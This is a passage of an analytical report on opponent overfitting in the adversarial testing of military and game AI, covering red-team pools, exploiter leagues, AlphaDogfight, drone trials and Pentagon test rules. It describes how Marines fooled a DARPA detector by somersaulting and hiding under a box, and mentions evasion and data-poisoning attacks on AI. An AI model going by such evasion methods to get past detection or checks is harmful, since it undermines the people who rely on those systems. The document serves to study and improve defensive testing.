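| DeepSeek | Growing pool | 74.3% | 61.7% | 12.6 points |
| DeepSeek | ShinkaEvolve | 78.0% | 34.2% | 43.8 points |
| DeepSeek | OpenEvolve | 68.8% | 31.2% | 37.6 points |
| Gemini | Growing pool | 77.6% | 53.0% | 24.6 points |
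| Gemini | ShinkaEvolve | 52.3% | 33.5% | 18.8 points |
| Gemini | OpenEvolve | 45.2% | 26.2% | 19.0 points |

With DeepSeek, ShinkaEvolve won slightly more often than the growing pool against the training opponents, but barely half as often as the growing pool against unseen opponents. A programme that tested only against the training opponents would have chosen ShinkaEvolve.

The Gemini results show why the opponent gap is a poor target on its own. The growing pool had the largest gap of the three methods, but it won far more games against unseen opponents. The other two had smaller gaps because they were weak against everyone. A programme that rewarded its developer for a small gap would favour a system that had never learned to beat the red team.

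The growing pool may not explain all of the improvement. The researchers' method also retested promising versions over 20 games per opponent instead of three, and gave extra weight to the current champion's hardest opponent. When the researchers removed one feature at a time in tests with Gemini, a combined score for win rate and winning margin fell from 0.521 to 0.450 without the growing pool and to 0.385 without the longer retests. Removing all three features gave 0.432, which is better than removing the retests alone. Each test was run only once, so that difference may be due to chance. The full method also used more computing than the methods it was compared with.

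The retests probably mattered because three games give very little information about a strategy. In preliminary trials, rankings from three games per opponent correlated at only 0.11 with rankings from 20 to 40 games. A live programme that adds red teams by cutting the number of runs against each could therefore select patches almost at random. It would need to combine results across red teams before choosing between patches.

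### Pools of earlier opponents

The simplest way to produce varied opponents is to save old copies of the learning agent. In air hockey, Orsula added a copy to the opponent pool every 1,000 episodes, replacing a random old one once the pool was full. Each episode's opponent was drawn at random from the pool, so the agent had to remember how to beat earlier styles.

Saved copies of a single learner tend to resemble one another, so Orsula also trained agents with different rewards. The aggressive agent's reward for scoring equaled its penalty for conceding, the defensive agent got no reward for scoring, and the balanced agent fell in between. Eight saved copies of each, plus the baseline, formed a starting pool of 25 opponents for training a new agent. The air hockey scores do not separate the benefit of varied styles from that of keeping old opponents.

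Using a pool of opponents does not guarantee that training will converge when both sides are learning, because each side keeps changing the problem the other is trying to solve. Hammar and Stadler (2020), in *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*, used a pool while training an attacker and a defender together on a very small network. Their method did better than two simpler ones, but they report that getting the strategies to converge remained a challenge.

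A pool is also limited to tactics that somebody has already tried. In the boat contest, for example, only champions joined the growing pool, and they had all succeeded at the same task. A clumsy opponent with one unusual and effective trick might never have become a champion.

### Leagues with exploiters

A league addresses this problem by training some of its members solely to find weaknesses in others. The best-known example is AlphaStar, a program that DeepMind built for the war game StarCraft II in 2019. Its main agents trained against themselves and a large collection of earlier players. DeepMind also trained agents called exploiters to find weaknesses. Some exploiters concentrated on beating the current main agents, while others targeted the whole league.

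An exploiter does not have to be good at the game in general, so it can specialise in a simple trick that a main agent would have no reason to learn. A saved copy of the exploiter then joins the league, and the main agents must learn to counter the trick while still beating the other agents. The red-team equivalent is a developer who builds a new adversary at every stage and keeps all the old ones.

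AlphaStar later played anonymously on the public game server and reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players. It had not trained against these players, and DeepMind had no part in designing their play. But they did not know they were facing AlphaStar, so they could not prepare for it. The result is good evidence of performance against a wide range of ordinary opponents, but weaker evidence of performance against an enemy who studies the system first. The method also takes a lot of computation, since twelve agents had to train together for 44 days.

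Researchers have since applied leagues to air combat. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) simulates close-range fights between groups of aircraft, with flight characteristics based on the French Rafale fighter. Separate policies for fighting and escaping control the individual aircraft, and a commander policy chooses which one each aircraft uses. The training includes league play against increasingly difficult opponents, which the paper presents as a critical way to prevent overfitting to particular opponents. Two of the paper's authors work for armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency.

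Their simulator keeps every aircraft at a constant altitude and gives all sides perfect information. This speeds up training, but no league in that simulator could produce an enemy that climbs out of reach, as Russian drones did over Ukraine in 2025.

### Searches that reward difference

Exploiters differ from one another because they search for different weaknesses. Another approach is to reward an opponent directly for behaving differently from those already found. MAP-Elites, a method introduced in 2015, divides possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the best performer found so far in each cell. For a drone red team, one axis of the grid might be altitude and the other the number of drones. The search would then keep the most damaging high-altitude attack with three drones even if a low-altitude attack with twenty did more damage.

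A grid-based search preserves tactics that an ordinary search would discard early, including some that become useful only after the defence has changed. But a person must choose the grid, and one based on altitude and numbers would leave out the choice of control link. Many of the preserved behaviours may also be harmless, and a live programme cannot fly them all.

The opponents have to vary, not just the system trained against them. Li and colleagues describe ShinkaEvolve as a method that rejects new programs too similar to those it already has. With DeepSeek, it still had the largest opponent gap in their study, at 43.8 points. It produced varied versions of the blue system, but all of them had to beat the same fixed opponents. A developer who tries many different patches against one red team faces much the same problem.

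### Who makes the unseen opponents

In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop of 25 specialists from universities, industry and government. They found that network-defence simulators typically use attackers with fixed strategies, and warn that defenders trained only on these are likely to do badly elsewhere. They recommend attackers that act partly at random, switch strategy during an attack and adapt to the defender. They also suggest using language models as attackers, which might produce varied behaviour without scripting.

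The same shortage of opponents affects the tests. Most of these studies used very few unseen opponents, which often came from the same source as the training opponents:

| Study | Unseen opponents | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Orsula | 1 | The same researcher and learning method |
| Foley and Highnam | 1 for each defender | The other scripted attacker in the contest |
| Ramamurthy and Dhir | 1 for each defender | The other scripted attacker in the contest |
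| King and colleagues | 2 | Slower versions of the training attackers |
| Mujtaba and colleagues | 3 | Versions of B-line with new targets |
| Shen | 1 for each guard | The same researcher and learning method |
| Li and colleagues | 5 | Hand-written programs, some using the same techniques as the training opponents |

A test against a single unseen opponent can prove that a system has overfitted, as the air hockey match did. It is much less useful for showing that a system has not overfitted, because the next opponent may be quite different. Even an average over five opponents has a standard error of about 7 points, assuming the same 15-point spread between opponents as in the earlier statistical example.

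Similar opponents make the problem worse, because a system can pass the test by learning what they have in common. In the boat contest, one training opponent assigned roles by auction and steered round obstacles in a swirling pattern. One unseen opponent also used an auction, and another used a swirling pattern. The measured gap of 12.6 points may therefore understate how far the growing pool's win rate would fall against a team with entirely different methods.

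Good opponents are scarce partly because they are hard to build. Ramamurthy and Dhir limited their cross-test to the two supplied attackers for this reason. Competitions can spread the work, because every entrant supplies an opponent built to win. Li and colleagues entered one of their strategies in a 2026 capture-the-flag competition, where it came first in the round-robin with real boats and third in simulation. These placings reflect play against strategies from outside the research team, but they do not measure an opponent gap.

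A competition provides this kind of evidence only if its organisers use opponents that the entrants have not trained against. CAGE Challenge 1 scored every defender against B-line, Meander and a third attacker that did nothing. Foley and Highnam's controller, which won, had trained against both B-line and Meander.

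## Observed cases: military trials in which the opponent changed

Militaries rarely publish enough detail about their trials for outsiders to see what happened when the opponent changed. Two of the better documented trials, both American, are a one-day test of software for detecting people and a simulated dogfighting contest whose entrants met several kinds of opponent in turn.

### Squad X and the cardboard box

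DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called Squad X to give infantry squads robots and sensors that could warn them of threats. One prototype had to detect people approaching a squad in a city. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* describes the prototype's test, drawing on *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) by the former Pentagon analyst Paul Scharre. For six days, Marines walked around in front of the detector to supply training data. On the seventh, they played a game that any Marine could win by touching the robot undetected.

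Eight Marines tried to reach a DARPA robot in the middle of a traffic circle, and it detected none of them, according to Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023). Two somersaulted for 300 metres, and another walked behind branches from a fir tree. Two hid under a cardboard box, and "you could hear them giggling the whole time", recalled Phil Root, who managed the programme.

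Scharre's explanation is that the software had learned to detect people walking, a narrower skill than detecting people. Unlike the attackers that beat KataGo, the Marines found the weakness without any computing or thousands of practice games. But they knew what the detector had been trained on because they had supplied the data, an advantage an enemy would lack. The test changed the red team's tactics but not its members, so a programme that can't afford a second red team might still learn something by telling the first one to change its tactics.

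The detector missed all eight attempts, but that is a small sample. If the attempts were independent, a detector with a true detection rate of 31% would still miss all eight about one time in 20. The attempts weren't fully independent, because some of the Marines used the same trick. Neither account includes the detection rate for Marines who simply walked up to the robot, which is needed to calculate an opponent gap.

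The detector also had not been through repeated red-blue cycles. It was an early prototype, tested once against a new kind of behaviour. The case is good evidence that a system can be fragile to behaviour outside its training set, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the developers had added somersaults, boxes and branches to the data and tested again. The detector might have learned to recognise people in general, or only people using those three tactics.

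A DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider that the next experiment showed "a detection ability that exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment". That is a fair reply to anyone who judges the whole programme by the game, and Scharre also told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do by 2023. But a more challenging environment does not necessarily include a more inventive opponent, and the spokesperson did not say whether anyone had tried to fool the improved detector.

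### AlphaDogfight: a sequence of opponents

In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials of 2019 and 2020, the change of opponent was part of the plan. Eight teams wrote software agents to fly a simulated F-16 in one-on-one dogfights. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator, ran the contest and wrote the first opponents, which DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe in order of difficulty:

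- **Zombie** flew straight and level, like a cruise missile.
- **Rosie** made small changes of height and speed at set times.
- **Bud** recognised the state of the fight and chose a scripted response, roughly as a novice pilot might.
- **AlphaMav** had learned by self-play and stood in for an expert pilot.

APL gave its agents to the teams before the first event and kept updating them, so the early trials measured performance against opponents that the teams could practise against at home. Later events brought in opponents that APL had not written:

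| Event | Opponents | How familiar they were |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 and January 2020 | APL's agents | Teams had APL agents to train against |
| May 2020 | Rival teams' agents | The first event between the teams |
| 18 August 2020 | Five APL agents | From the same source as the practice agents |
| 19 August 2020 | Rival teams' agents | Teams had met earlier versions |
| 20 August 2020 | The top four teams' agents, then a human pilot | Rivals from the day before, and a new pilot |

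Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, led after the first two days of the August final. On the third day it beat the fourth-placed team 17–2 and then Lockheed Martin 16–4. Finally, it won all five fights against an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the US Air Force's weapons instructor course.

The cumulative score over both days decided which four teams went through. Separate rankings for each day would have made the sequence a useful test of opponent overfitting, because a team that did well against APL's familiar agents but badly against its rivals would have stood out.

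The human pilot was the only opponent who could change tactics during a match. DeMay and colleagues report that Banger lost quickly in the first four fights while using tactics close to standard F-16 manoeuvres. In the fifth, Banger turned sharply out of the plane of the fight, survived the opening passes and lasted longer, but still lost. Five fights are too few to show how far a pilot could have adapted, and an agent with a true win rate of only 55% would win all five about one time in 20.

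Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0, although it had lost to Heron's by a wide margin. Beating an expert pilot attracted the most attention, but it did not show which of the two best agents was stronger.

### How one team chose its practice opponents

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent Lockheed's team prepared, which combined three specialists. One tried to get behind the enemy, one took risky shots that did the most damage, and one took safer shots. A selector chose among them ten times a second.

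The agent began with easy scripted opponents. Once it won more often than it lost, the team added harder ones, including its own earlier versions, its specialists flying alone, and agents meant to mimic those of rival teams. In total it trained against 30 opponents as well as itself. The training program selected difficult opponents more often, but gave every opponent between 0.2% and 11.7% of the fights. Because of the lower limit, the agent never entirely stopped practising against opponents it already beat.

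To choose the version to submit, the team compared 13 candidates over 100 fights against each of three opponents. It picked these because they resembled earlier versions of rivals' agents, but all three were Lockheed's own work: the first version of the combined agent and the two shooting specialists. The table gives wins minus losses for five of the candidates:

| Candidate | Against the first version | Against the safer shooter | Against the riskier shooter | Total |
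|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 1 | 17 | 56 |
| 7 | 34 | 31 | 46 | 111 |
| 9b (submitted) | 49 | 36 | 49 | 134 |
| 10 | 43 | 12 | 36 | 91 |
| 11b | 47 | 43 | 36 | 126 |

A team that tested only against the first version would have seen no progress between candidates 2 and 7, though candidate 7 was far better against both shooters. The choice between 9b and 11b was much less certain, because 9b led by 8 points and the standard error of the difference between their totals is about 19 points if the fights were independent.

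Candidate 9b won 64% of these in-house fights. In the final event it won 65% against PhysicsAI, the third-placed team, and 20% against Heron. The opponent gap is therefore −1 point if PhysicsAI is counted as the new opponent and 44 points if Heron is. The comparison is rough, because the in-house fights started from a mix of positions and the knockout rounds started from neutral ones.

Heron's agent may simply have been better than Lockheed's. DeMay and colleagues attribute its success to accurate head-on attacks, and Lockheed's two shooting specialists also attacked head-on, so the tactic was not new to Lockheed's agent. To tell whether Lockheed's agent lost because its opponent was stronger or because it had overfitted, somebody would have to fly an early version of it against Heron's final agent and see whether the later training had helped.

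### Perfect information

No opponent in the contest could hide, because the simulator gave each agent the enemy's exact position, speed and orientation. Instead of simulating bullets, it registered damage whenever an aircraft was 500 to 3,000 feet from its enemy and inside a narrow cone in front of the enemy's nose. Heron's precise head-on attacks suited these rules well.

An Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the broadcast warned that perfect information never occurs in real combat, Aviation Today reported. DeMay and colleagues also list perfect information among the contest's unrealistic features. Because of it, the opponents could vary in how they flew but not in how they jammed, deceived or avoided sensors. An agent that coped with all of them had shown dogfighting skill, but might still fail against an enemy whose position it had to estimate from a noisy radar.

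### Drone trials in 2026

A more recent series of competitions, called Gauntlets, made conditions harder between rounds. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program buys small attack drones after these competitions. Some of the drones are partly autonomous. The Neros Archer, for example, can fly itself to a target its operator has chosen (Terrill, 2026, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition*).

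In the first Gauntlet, early in 2026, drones attacked stationary targets up to 10 kilometres away and faced no jamming, according to Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions*. For the second Gauntlet, Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* described plans for continuous electronic warfare and longer ranges, and Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* predicted far more aggressive counter-drone defences. *Ukrainian producer that neutralized more than 7,000 drones over 100 square kilometers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian company Phantom Defense played the enemy.

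*Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that only 24% of drones reached 10 kilometres in the first Gauntlet, while all 11 platforms that flew the long-distance test in the second reached 15 kilometres. This improvement is encouraging, but the first figure counts individual drones and the second counts drone models. The entrants, site and missions had also changed, so the results can't show how any one system coped with a new opponent.

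Individual rankings are just as hard to interpret. Skycutter, a British company, scored 99.3 in the first round with a drone guided by fibre-optic cable. In the second round, it came fourth at long range and missed the top five in close-quarters fighting. It is unclear whether the changed conditions caused this weaker result. Jamming is an unlikely cause if Skycutter flew the same model again, because a cable-guided drone has no radio link to jam. Factors unrelated to the enemy also affected results. Autonomy Global notes that some companies did poorly in the first round because soldiers found their controls or instructions hard to use.

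The next round may come closer to having a fixed red team, because Phantom Defense has an invitation to continue testing. If it uses the same methods again, companies that improved their drones after the second Gauntlet will face an opponent they already know.

### Why documented failures are rare

Governments have a good reason to keep such failures secret, because an enemy can learn from a published account which tactic works. For example, the Go expert who studied another attacker's games needed only a few attempts to beat KataGo with one method. Some unclassified material is also restricted, such as the final report behind APL's article on AlphaDogfight, which is marked "For Official Use Only".

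The results that agencies publish tend to be favorable. In DARPA's *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018), robots find enemy positions early enough for Marines to fire before the enemy notices them. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) reports further progress. Neither release mentions the game in which eight Marines reached a robot unseen, which Scharre's book brought to wide attention in 2023. But the date of that game is unclear, and it may have been part of a different experiment.

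Companies have money at stake as well. The Pentagon used rankings in the second Gauntlet to help decide how many drones to buy, and Terrill reports orders of 14,000 from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial Autonomy, the winner at long range. Perennial says its drones proved reliable in heavily contested conditions, but that claim comes from its own press release. A company that published the tactics its drones could not handle would help its competitors and possibly the enemy.

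Some systems have no relevant test history to publish. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* that most commercial firms could not get access to ranges with battlefield-like conditions. If a drone has never flown against serious jamming in a trial, its failure in combat may reflect too little testing rather than repeated testing against the wrong opponent.

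Even a full test history would usually lack a comparison group. To tell whether patching widened the opponent gap, testers have to keep the unpatched version working and use scarce flights on it. Without those flights, they cannot tell whether a patched drone that fails against a new jammer was overfitted to the old one or whether the new jammer would have defeated every version. The same uncertainty applies to the war in Ukraine, because Russia's changes of tactics are public but most earlier trials of the defences they defeated are not.

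The public cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Agencies and companies announce successes, while a failure is more likely to spread if it makes a good story, as the cardboard box did. Counting these cases therefore gives no reliable estimate of how often patched systems fail against new opponents.

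## What official test rules require of opponents

American test rules require testers to withhold some data from developers and to make the simulated enemy realistic. But the Pentagon's main manual on testing military AI does not require testers to hold an opponent in reserve or to replace a familiar one. Pentagon directives and manuals are binding, while its guidebooks only give advice. There is little public evidence of what testers do in practice.

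### Test data that developers never see

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire testing measures how well a system survives attack and how well its own weapons work. The manual divides data into four sets:

| Dataset | Purpose | Do developers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Yes |
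| Validation | Checking what it has learned and adjusting the training settings | Yes |
| Test | Assessing the trained model | Yes, so that developers and testers evaluate it consistently |
| Independent test | Judging how it performs in operational use | No |

The independent test set must share no examples with the other sets. It must also represent real operations and allow for false or faulty inputs. The agency that runs the operational test keeps the set from the developer, with help from a "trusted agent" whom the programme manager and the testers appoint together. Otherwise, the developer could tune the system to the test data and get a score that is too high.

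These rules stop a developer from training on the test recordings, but they do less to prevent opponent overfitting. Suppose the tester in the drone-defence example records 20 new flights by the usual red team, all at about 100 metres, and keeps them sealed. None of these recordings is in the developer's data, so they satisfy the rule against shared examples. But the developer has already adapted the system to low flights, so it will probably do well on these too.

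The independent set must also include examples unlike the training data, so the tester would have to add some. The aim is to show that the system can cope with "diverse and changing operational and environmental conditions". Attacks from above two kilometres would fit that description, but low attacks in snow arguably would too. The manual, as issued in December 2024, has no rule about withholding opponents from developers or changing them between tests.

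The manual also sets no limit on how often testers may score new versions on the same independent set, although the developer learns a little about the sealed data from each score. Enlarging the set over time would help, but the manual lists this only as something testing may include. It also suggests, but does not require, judging a test partly by how much its data differ from the training data.

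Beyond its rules on datasets, the manual requires testers to evaluate the AI as part of the complete system. It also requires live-fire tests to include attacks on the AI itself, such as corrupting its training data or deceiving it during use. The manual calls deception "evasion" and defines it broadly enough to cover the Marines who hid from a detector under a cardboard box. It is less clear that the definition covers a drone that simply flies higher than the developer expected.

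### Systems outside the AI manual

The Department of Defense AI manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. It also excludes generative AI and "other advanced types of AI". The department plans to update the manual once testing procedures for these methods mature.

Researchers have measured an opponent gap mostly in systems trained with reinforcement learning, including KataGo, the simulated robots, the air hockey players and the network defenders. The rule on independent test data therefore does not cover the systems with the strongest evidence of opponent overfitting.

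The manual may cover only part of some weapons. For example, a drone defence might combine a camera model trained on labelled pictures, which the manual covers, with a program trained by reinforcement learning to assign interceptors, which it does not cover. The manual does not explain how testers should treat such a combination.

A reasonable argument for the exclusion is that a reinforcement learner's actions change what happens next, so recorded situations are a poor test of it. Testing it requires a live or simulated opponent, and the manual has no procedure for choosing one.

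However, armed forces are already using some of the excluded technology. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's generative AI model, in Operation Epic Fury.

### Likely and dangerous enemy tactics

A system that the AI manual doesn't cover may still have to face a realistic enemy in testing. The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), which took effect on the same day as the AI manual, makes no exception for particular kinds of AI. It requires operational testers, where applicable, to represent the enemy's "most likely and most dangerous validated courses of action". These include jamming, cyberattacks by a red team, realistic numbers of enemy weapons and threats that use AI.

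The most dangerous attack depends on the system. In the drone-defence example, it was the low approach until the developer patched the system by moving the radar's sweep time to the horizon, after which it was the high approach. A tester who applied the rule to the patched system would have to make the red team use the high approach.

The manual requires testers to assess the risks to a system's mission and to update the assessment at each acquisition decision and whenever the threat, the system or the mission changes. The assessment must describe possible attacks and recommend tests. But it is a written analysis based on intelligence and what engineers and operators know, so it may miss an attack that nobody has imagined.

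The word "validated" may narrow the rule further, because a tactic that an enemy has already used is easier to validate than one that an opponent might invent. Two of the Marines succeeded by somersaulting for 300 metres, which would probably not be on a list of validated enemy tactics.

The manual also requires programmes to repeat regression tests for successive acquisition decisions. The acquisition pathway, the set of procedures the Pentagon uses for a particular kind of purchase, determines whether programmes must repeat adversarial tests. On some pathways, a programme might therefore confirm that its old fixes still work without facing a simulated enemy again.

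### Retesting autonomous weapons

DoD Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, along with some less autonomous ones. It requires realistic testing, partly to ensure that these weapons work as expected against adaptive adversaries. A red team that repeats the same approach in every test can't provide evidence that they do.

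The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems reprints some of the directive's testing rules. Any change made after a weapon's first operational test must go through appropriate testing to ensure that it has not weakened critical safety features. The organisation that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's design or operating environment that require more testing. This monitoring is meant to maintain confidence that the weapon will avoid unintended attacks and resist interference.

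These retesting rules are mainly about safety. A patched drone defence could still avoid firing at airliners while becoming much worse at stopping high-altitude attackers. Testers would find that decline only by measuring effectiveness again, against more than one kind of attack.

The directive also requires tests of whether engineers can quickly reprogram the AI on new data. That ability is valuable when an enemy changes tactics, as Russia did over Ukraine. But it also makes a system easier to patch between two tests against the same red team.

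It is not always clear which weapons the directive covers. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and argues that the Pentagon should update its definitions.

### Repeated cyber tests

The rules for cyberattacks are more explicit about repeated testing. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual issued under the Pentagon's newer name, applies to all the department's systems. It tells programmes to plan a "test-fix-test approach" across a system's life, and several of its provisions make it harder to rely on a stale red team:

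- Teams that are independent of the system's development must carry out the tests.
- Test plans must include all relevant tactics that intelligence and public sources attribute to attackers, and account for the most likely and most dangerous ones.
- Testers must check that a fix works and has not introduced a new weakness.
- They must reassess the risks when new methods of attack appear.
- They may not change a plan because they know that the system will fail.

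Checking a fix for new weaknesses could reveal a trade-off, but it would be less likely to reveal neglect, because in that case the fix itself does no harm. The requirement to include all relevant tactics protects better against neglect, at least for tactics that somebody has already seen.

A team can be independent of the developer and still bring the same habits to every test. The manual also requires testers to use adversarial tactics collaboratively, to make the best use of limited test time. This helps engineers find and fix faults, but it also makes the opponent more familiar.

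The manual also tells programmes to combine tests as far as possible, and it allows developmental and operational testers to evaluate data from the same event separately. Separate evaluation reduces the risk that one group's judgement will influence the other's, but it does not help if the developer has already adapted the system to the attacks in that event.

The manual allows testers to find new opponents through public or classified bug bounties, in which many people search a system for flaws. A bounty could produce much more varied attacks than a single team would. It suits software better than a drone defence, because few participants could attack the latter with real aircraft.

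### Advice on varied attacks

The Department of Defense guidebook's advice is closer to what a programme needs to detect opponent overfitting, but the guidebook is "not a directive", so programmes need not follow it. It recommends routine rounds of adversarial testing with "diverse attack vectors", which testers should adapt as they learn more about the system. A red team that did this would look for weaknesses in the current version instead of repeating its first attack. However, the guidebook does not specify who should design the attacks, so one team could design them all.

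The guidebook also warns against relying on repeated tests under identical conditions. Weather, terrain, enemy actions and other factors can combine in billions or trillions of ways. No programme can test them all, so a red team's habits may determine which ones go untested.

Testers' assumptions about the enemy may also be wrong because the enemy has misled them. The guidebook notes that rival states hide their plans and tactics and try to deceive American observers. A red team based on the best available intelligence could therefore be copying a deception, which is a reason to use several different opponents even when analysts are confident about the most likely one.

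The guidebook recommends that dedicated red teams keep trying to make a system fail after it enters service. It also advises testers to update their data regularly as threats change. Both practices would help against an enemy that changes tactics after the last official test, provided the red teams also change their tactics.

International commitments are much more general. The guidebook summarises the 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. By September 2025, 58 countries had endorsed it, including the United Kingdom, France and Japan but not Russia or China. The declaration calls for rigorous testing of military AI within its defined uses and throughout its life, but a country could meet that commitment with only one red team.

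### Who is available to play the enemy

Rules that call for varied opponents are useful only if programmes can find those opponents. In 2018, the Pentagon's operational test office reported shortages of red teams. Eight years later, the Department of War cyber manual still tells programmes to plan for any "low-supply but high-demand" test teams they need.

The Department of Defense survivability manual further limits the choice of red team by requiring National Security Agency certification for any team that takes part in tests on the department's information networks. The cyber manual does not require a certified red team on closed test ranges, so a programme that uses one can bring in a less established team as a second opponent. It will need another way to judge that team's skill.

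Testing autonomous systems also takes an unusual combination of skills. The Department of Defense guidebook describes military testers with no experience in autonomy and autonomy specialists with no experience in military testing. A red team that understands drones but not machine learning may miss how a learned system differs from an ordinary one.

DARPA's SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) programme aims to build a red team with the tools to attack AI in battlefield systems. Such a team could find faults that conventional testers miss. But if many programmes relied on the same team, developers could come to know its methods as well as those of any other fixed opponent.

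In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. The armed services' agencies run most operational tests, so the order did not directly reduce the number of red teams. But the office must approve the operational test plans of programmes on its oversight list. With fewer reviewers, it may be less likely to notice that a plan relies on an opponent the developer already knows.

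### What programmes are known to do

Programmes may not follow a published rule. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons for recognising targets, do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026).

The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. A different office oversees operational testing. The vacancies are a reason for caution about compliance in general, but they are not evidence that programmes break the rules on test data or enemy tactics.

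The table compares the rules and the guidebook's advice with practice in documented trials:

| Practice | Required | Advised | Documented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping test data from developers | Yes, for systems that the AI manual covers | Yes, separate test data | No clear example in the published trials |
| Using an opponent that developers have not met | No such rule in the AI manual | Not part of the guidebook's advice on adversarial testing | The human pilot in AlphaDogfight |
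| Changing the enemy's tactics | Operational tests must represent likely and dangerous tactics, where applicable | Yes, diverse attacks that adapt to the system | The Marines' game in Squad X |
| Testing again after a patch | Yes, for autonomous weapons and in cyber testing | Yes, throughout the system's life | KataGo-style retests with fresh adversaries are public only for games and simulations |

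AlphaDogfight and the Squad X game predate the 2024 manuals, so they show that such tests are practical but not whether programmes now comply with them. Both were DARPA research efforts, not acceptance tests for weapons about to enter service. Project Flytrap involved equipment closer to field use, but the published accounts do not establish whether the opposing force changed its tactics before a patched system returned for another test.

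## Designing tests with held-out, rotating and diverse red teams

Held-out opponents can reveal overfitting, but a programme that replaced its usual red team with them could no longer compare scores with earlier tests or check for regressions against the same opponent. If the usual team was based on intelligence about the enemy, the programme might also lose its best available imitation of that enemy.

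### What a fixed red team does well

An opponent that keeps changing can hide a decline. Singh (2026), in *Territory Paint Wars*, trained two programs against each other in a simple game of painting squares on a grid. After 8,000 practice games, one program won 73.5% of its games against a player that moved at random. After 12,000, it won 21.6%. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% because the partner was changing too. A military system tested against a red team that adapts after every test could likewise get worse while its score stayed flat.

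This supports keeping a fixed opponent for measurement, but not necessarily for training. Singh repaired the program by making the random player its opponent in 20% of practice games. Its win rate against that player then averaged 77.1% over ten training runs. But the program had now trained against the random player, so this figure does not measure its performance against unfamiliar opponents.

Testers need to repeat an old attack to check whether the fault it exposed has returned, but different people can run it. Suppose a patch for high-altitude drones undoes the improvement near the horizon. A scripted low approach would reveal this as well as a skilled red team could, and the team would be free to try something new. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommends automating tests as far as possible in its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024).

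A stronger argument for a fixed red team relies on intelligence about the enemy. If the red team fights as the real enemy does, the buyer wants a system specialised against it. However, the Defense Science Board found that the threats used to set a programme's requirements often differ from those used to assess the system years later. The Board suggests basing requirements on physical limits, which analysts can often establish early, and continually updating what is known about sensors and decision logic. For example, a propeller drone's top speed may change little for years, but its operators can change its altitude overnight. Even a red team that perfectly copies today's enemy does not show how that enemy might respond to the system's latest patch.

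Training against one opponent can also work better than most of the earlier experiments suggest. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes training a small language model to leak less information to an adversary. Leakage fell by 43.4 percentage points against the training opponent and by 37.6 against a held-out model from another company, so 86.5% of the improvement carried over. The test used only one held-out opponent, so it is hard to tell how typical this result is.

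A fixed regression set keeps most of these benefits. It would contain the usual red team's approach and every tactic that has beaten an earlier version, and the tester would report scores on this set separately from scores against new opponents. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar division for StarCraft II. It tests agents during training against one built-in opponent that takes little compute to run, and afterward against seven opponents. Those seven are also fixed, so developers could eventually overfit to them.

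### Building and guarding a held-out opponent

A held-out opponent is useful only if the developer cannot predict it. One workable procedure is:

1. The tester commissions opponents from groups with no connection to the developer or the usual red team, such as another armed service, an ally or a university laboratory. They receive the range rules and equipment limits but no account of earlier attacks.
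2. The tester checks that each opponent can beat at least one credible defence. Otherwise, a clumsy attack could make any system look robust.
3. Before testing, the tester records which opponents will attack, how many engagements each will get and what counts as a loss. A custodian keeps this record. The trusted agent who guards sealed data under the Pentagon's AI manual could do the same for opponents.
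4. The developer hands over a frozen version. The tester runs the engagements and keeps the recordings.
5. The tester releases results under rules agreed in advance and records who has learned what.

It is hard to keep recordings of the attack from the developer. The blue system's own logs contain the attackers' radar tracks, and the developer's engineers are often needed to operate a prototype. If they are on the range, they can see where the drones came from. The tester then has to use a separately trained crew or accept that the developer will learn the attack when it is flown.

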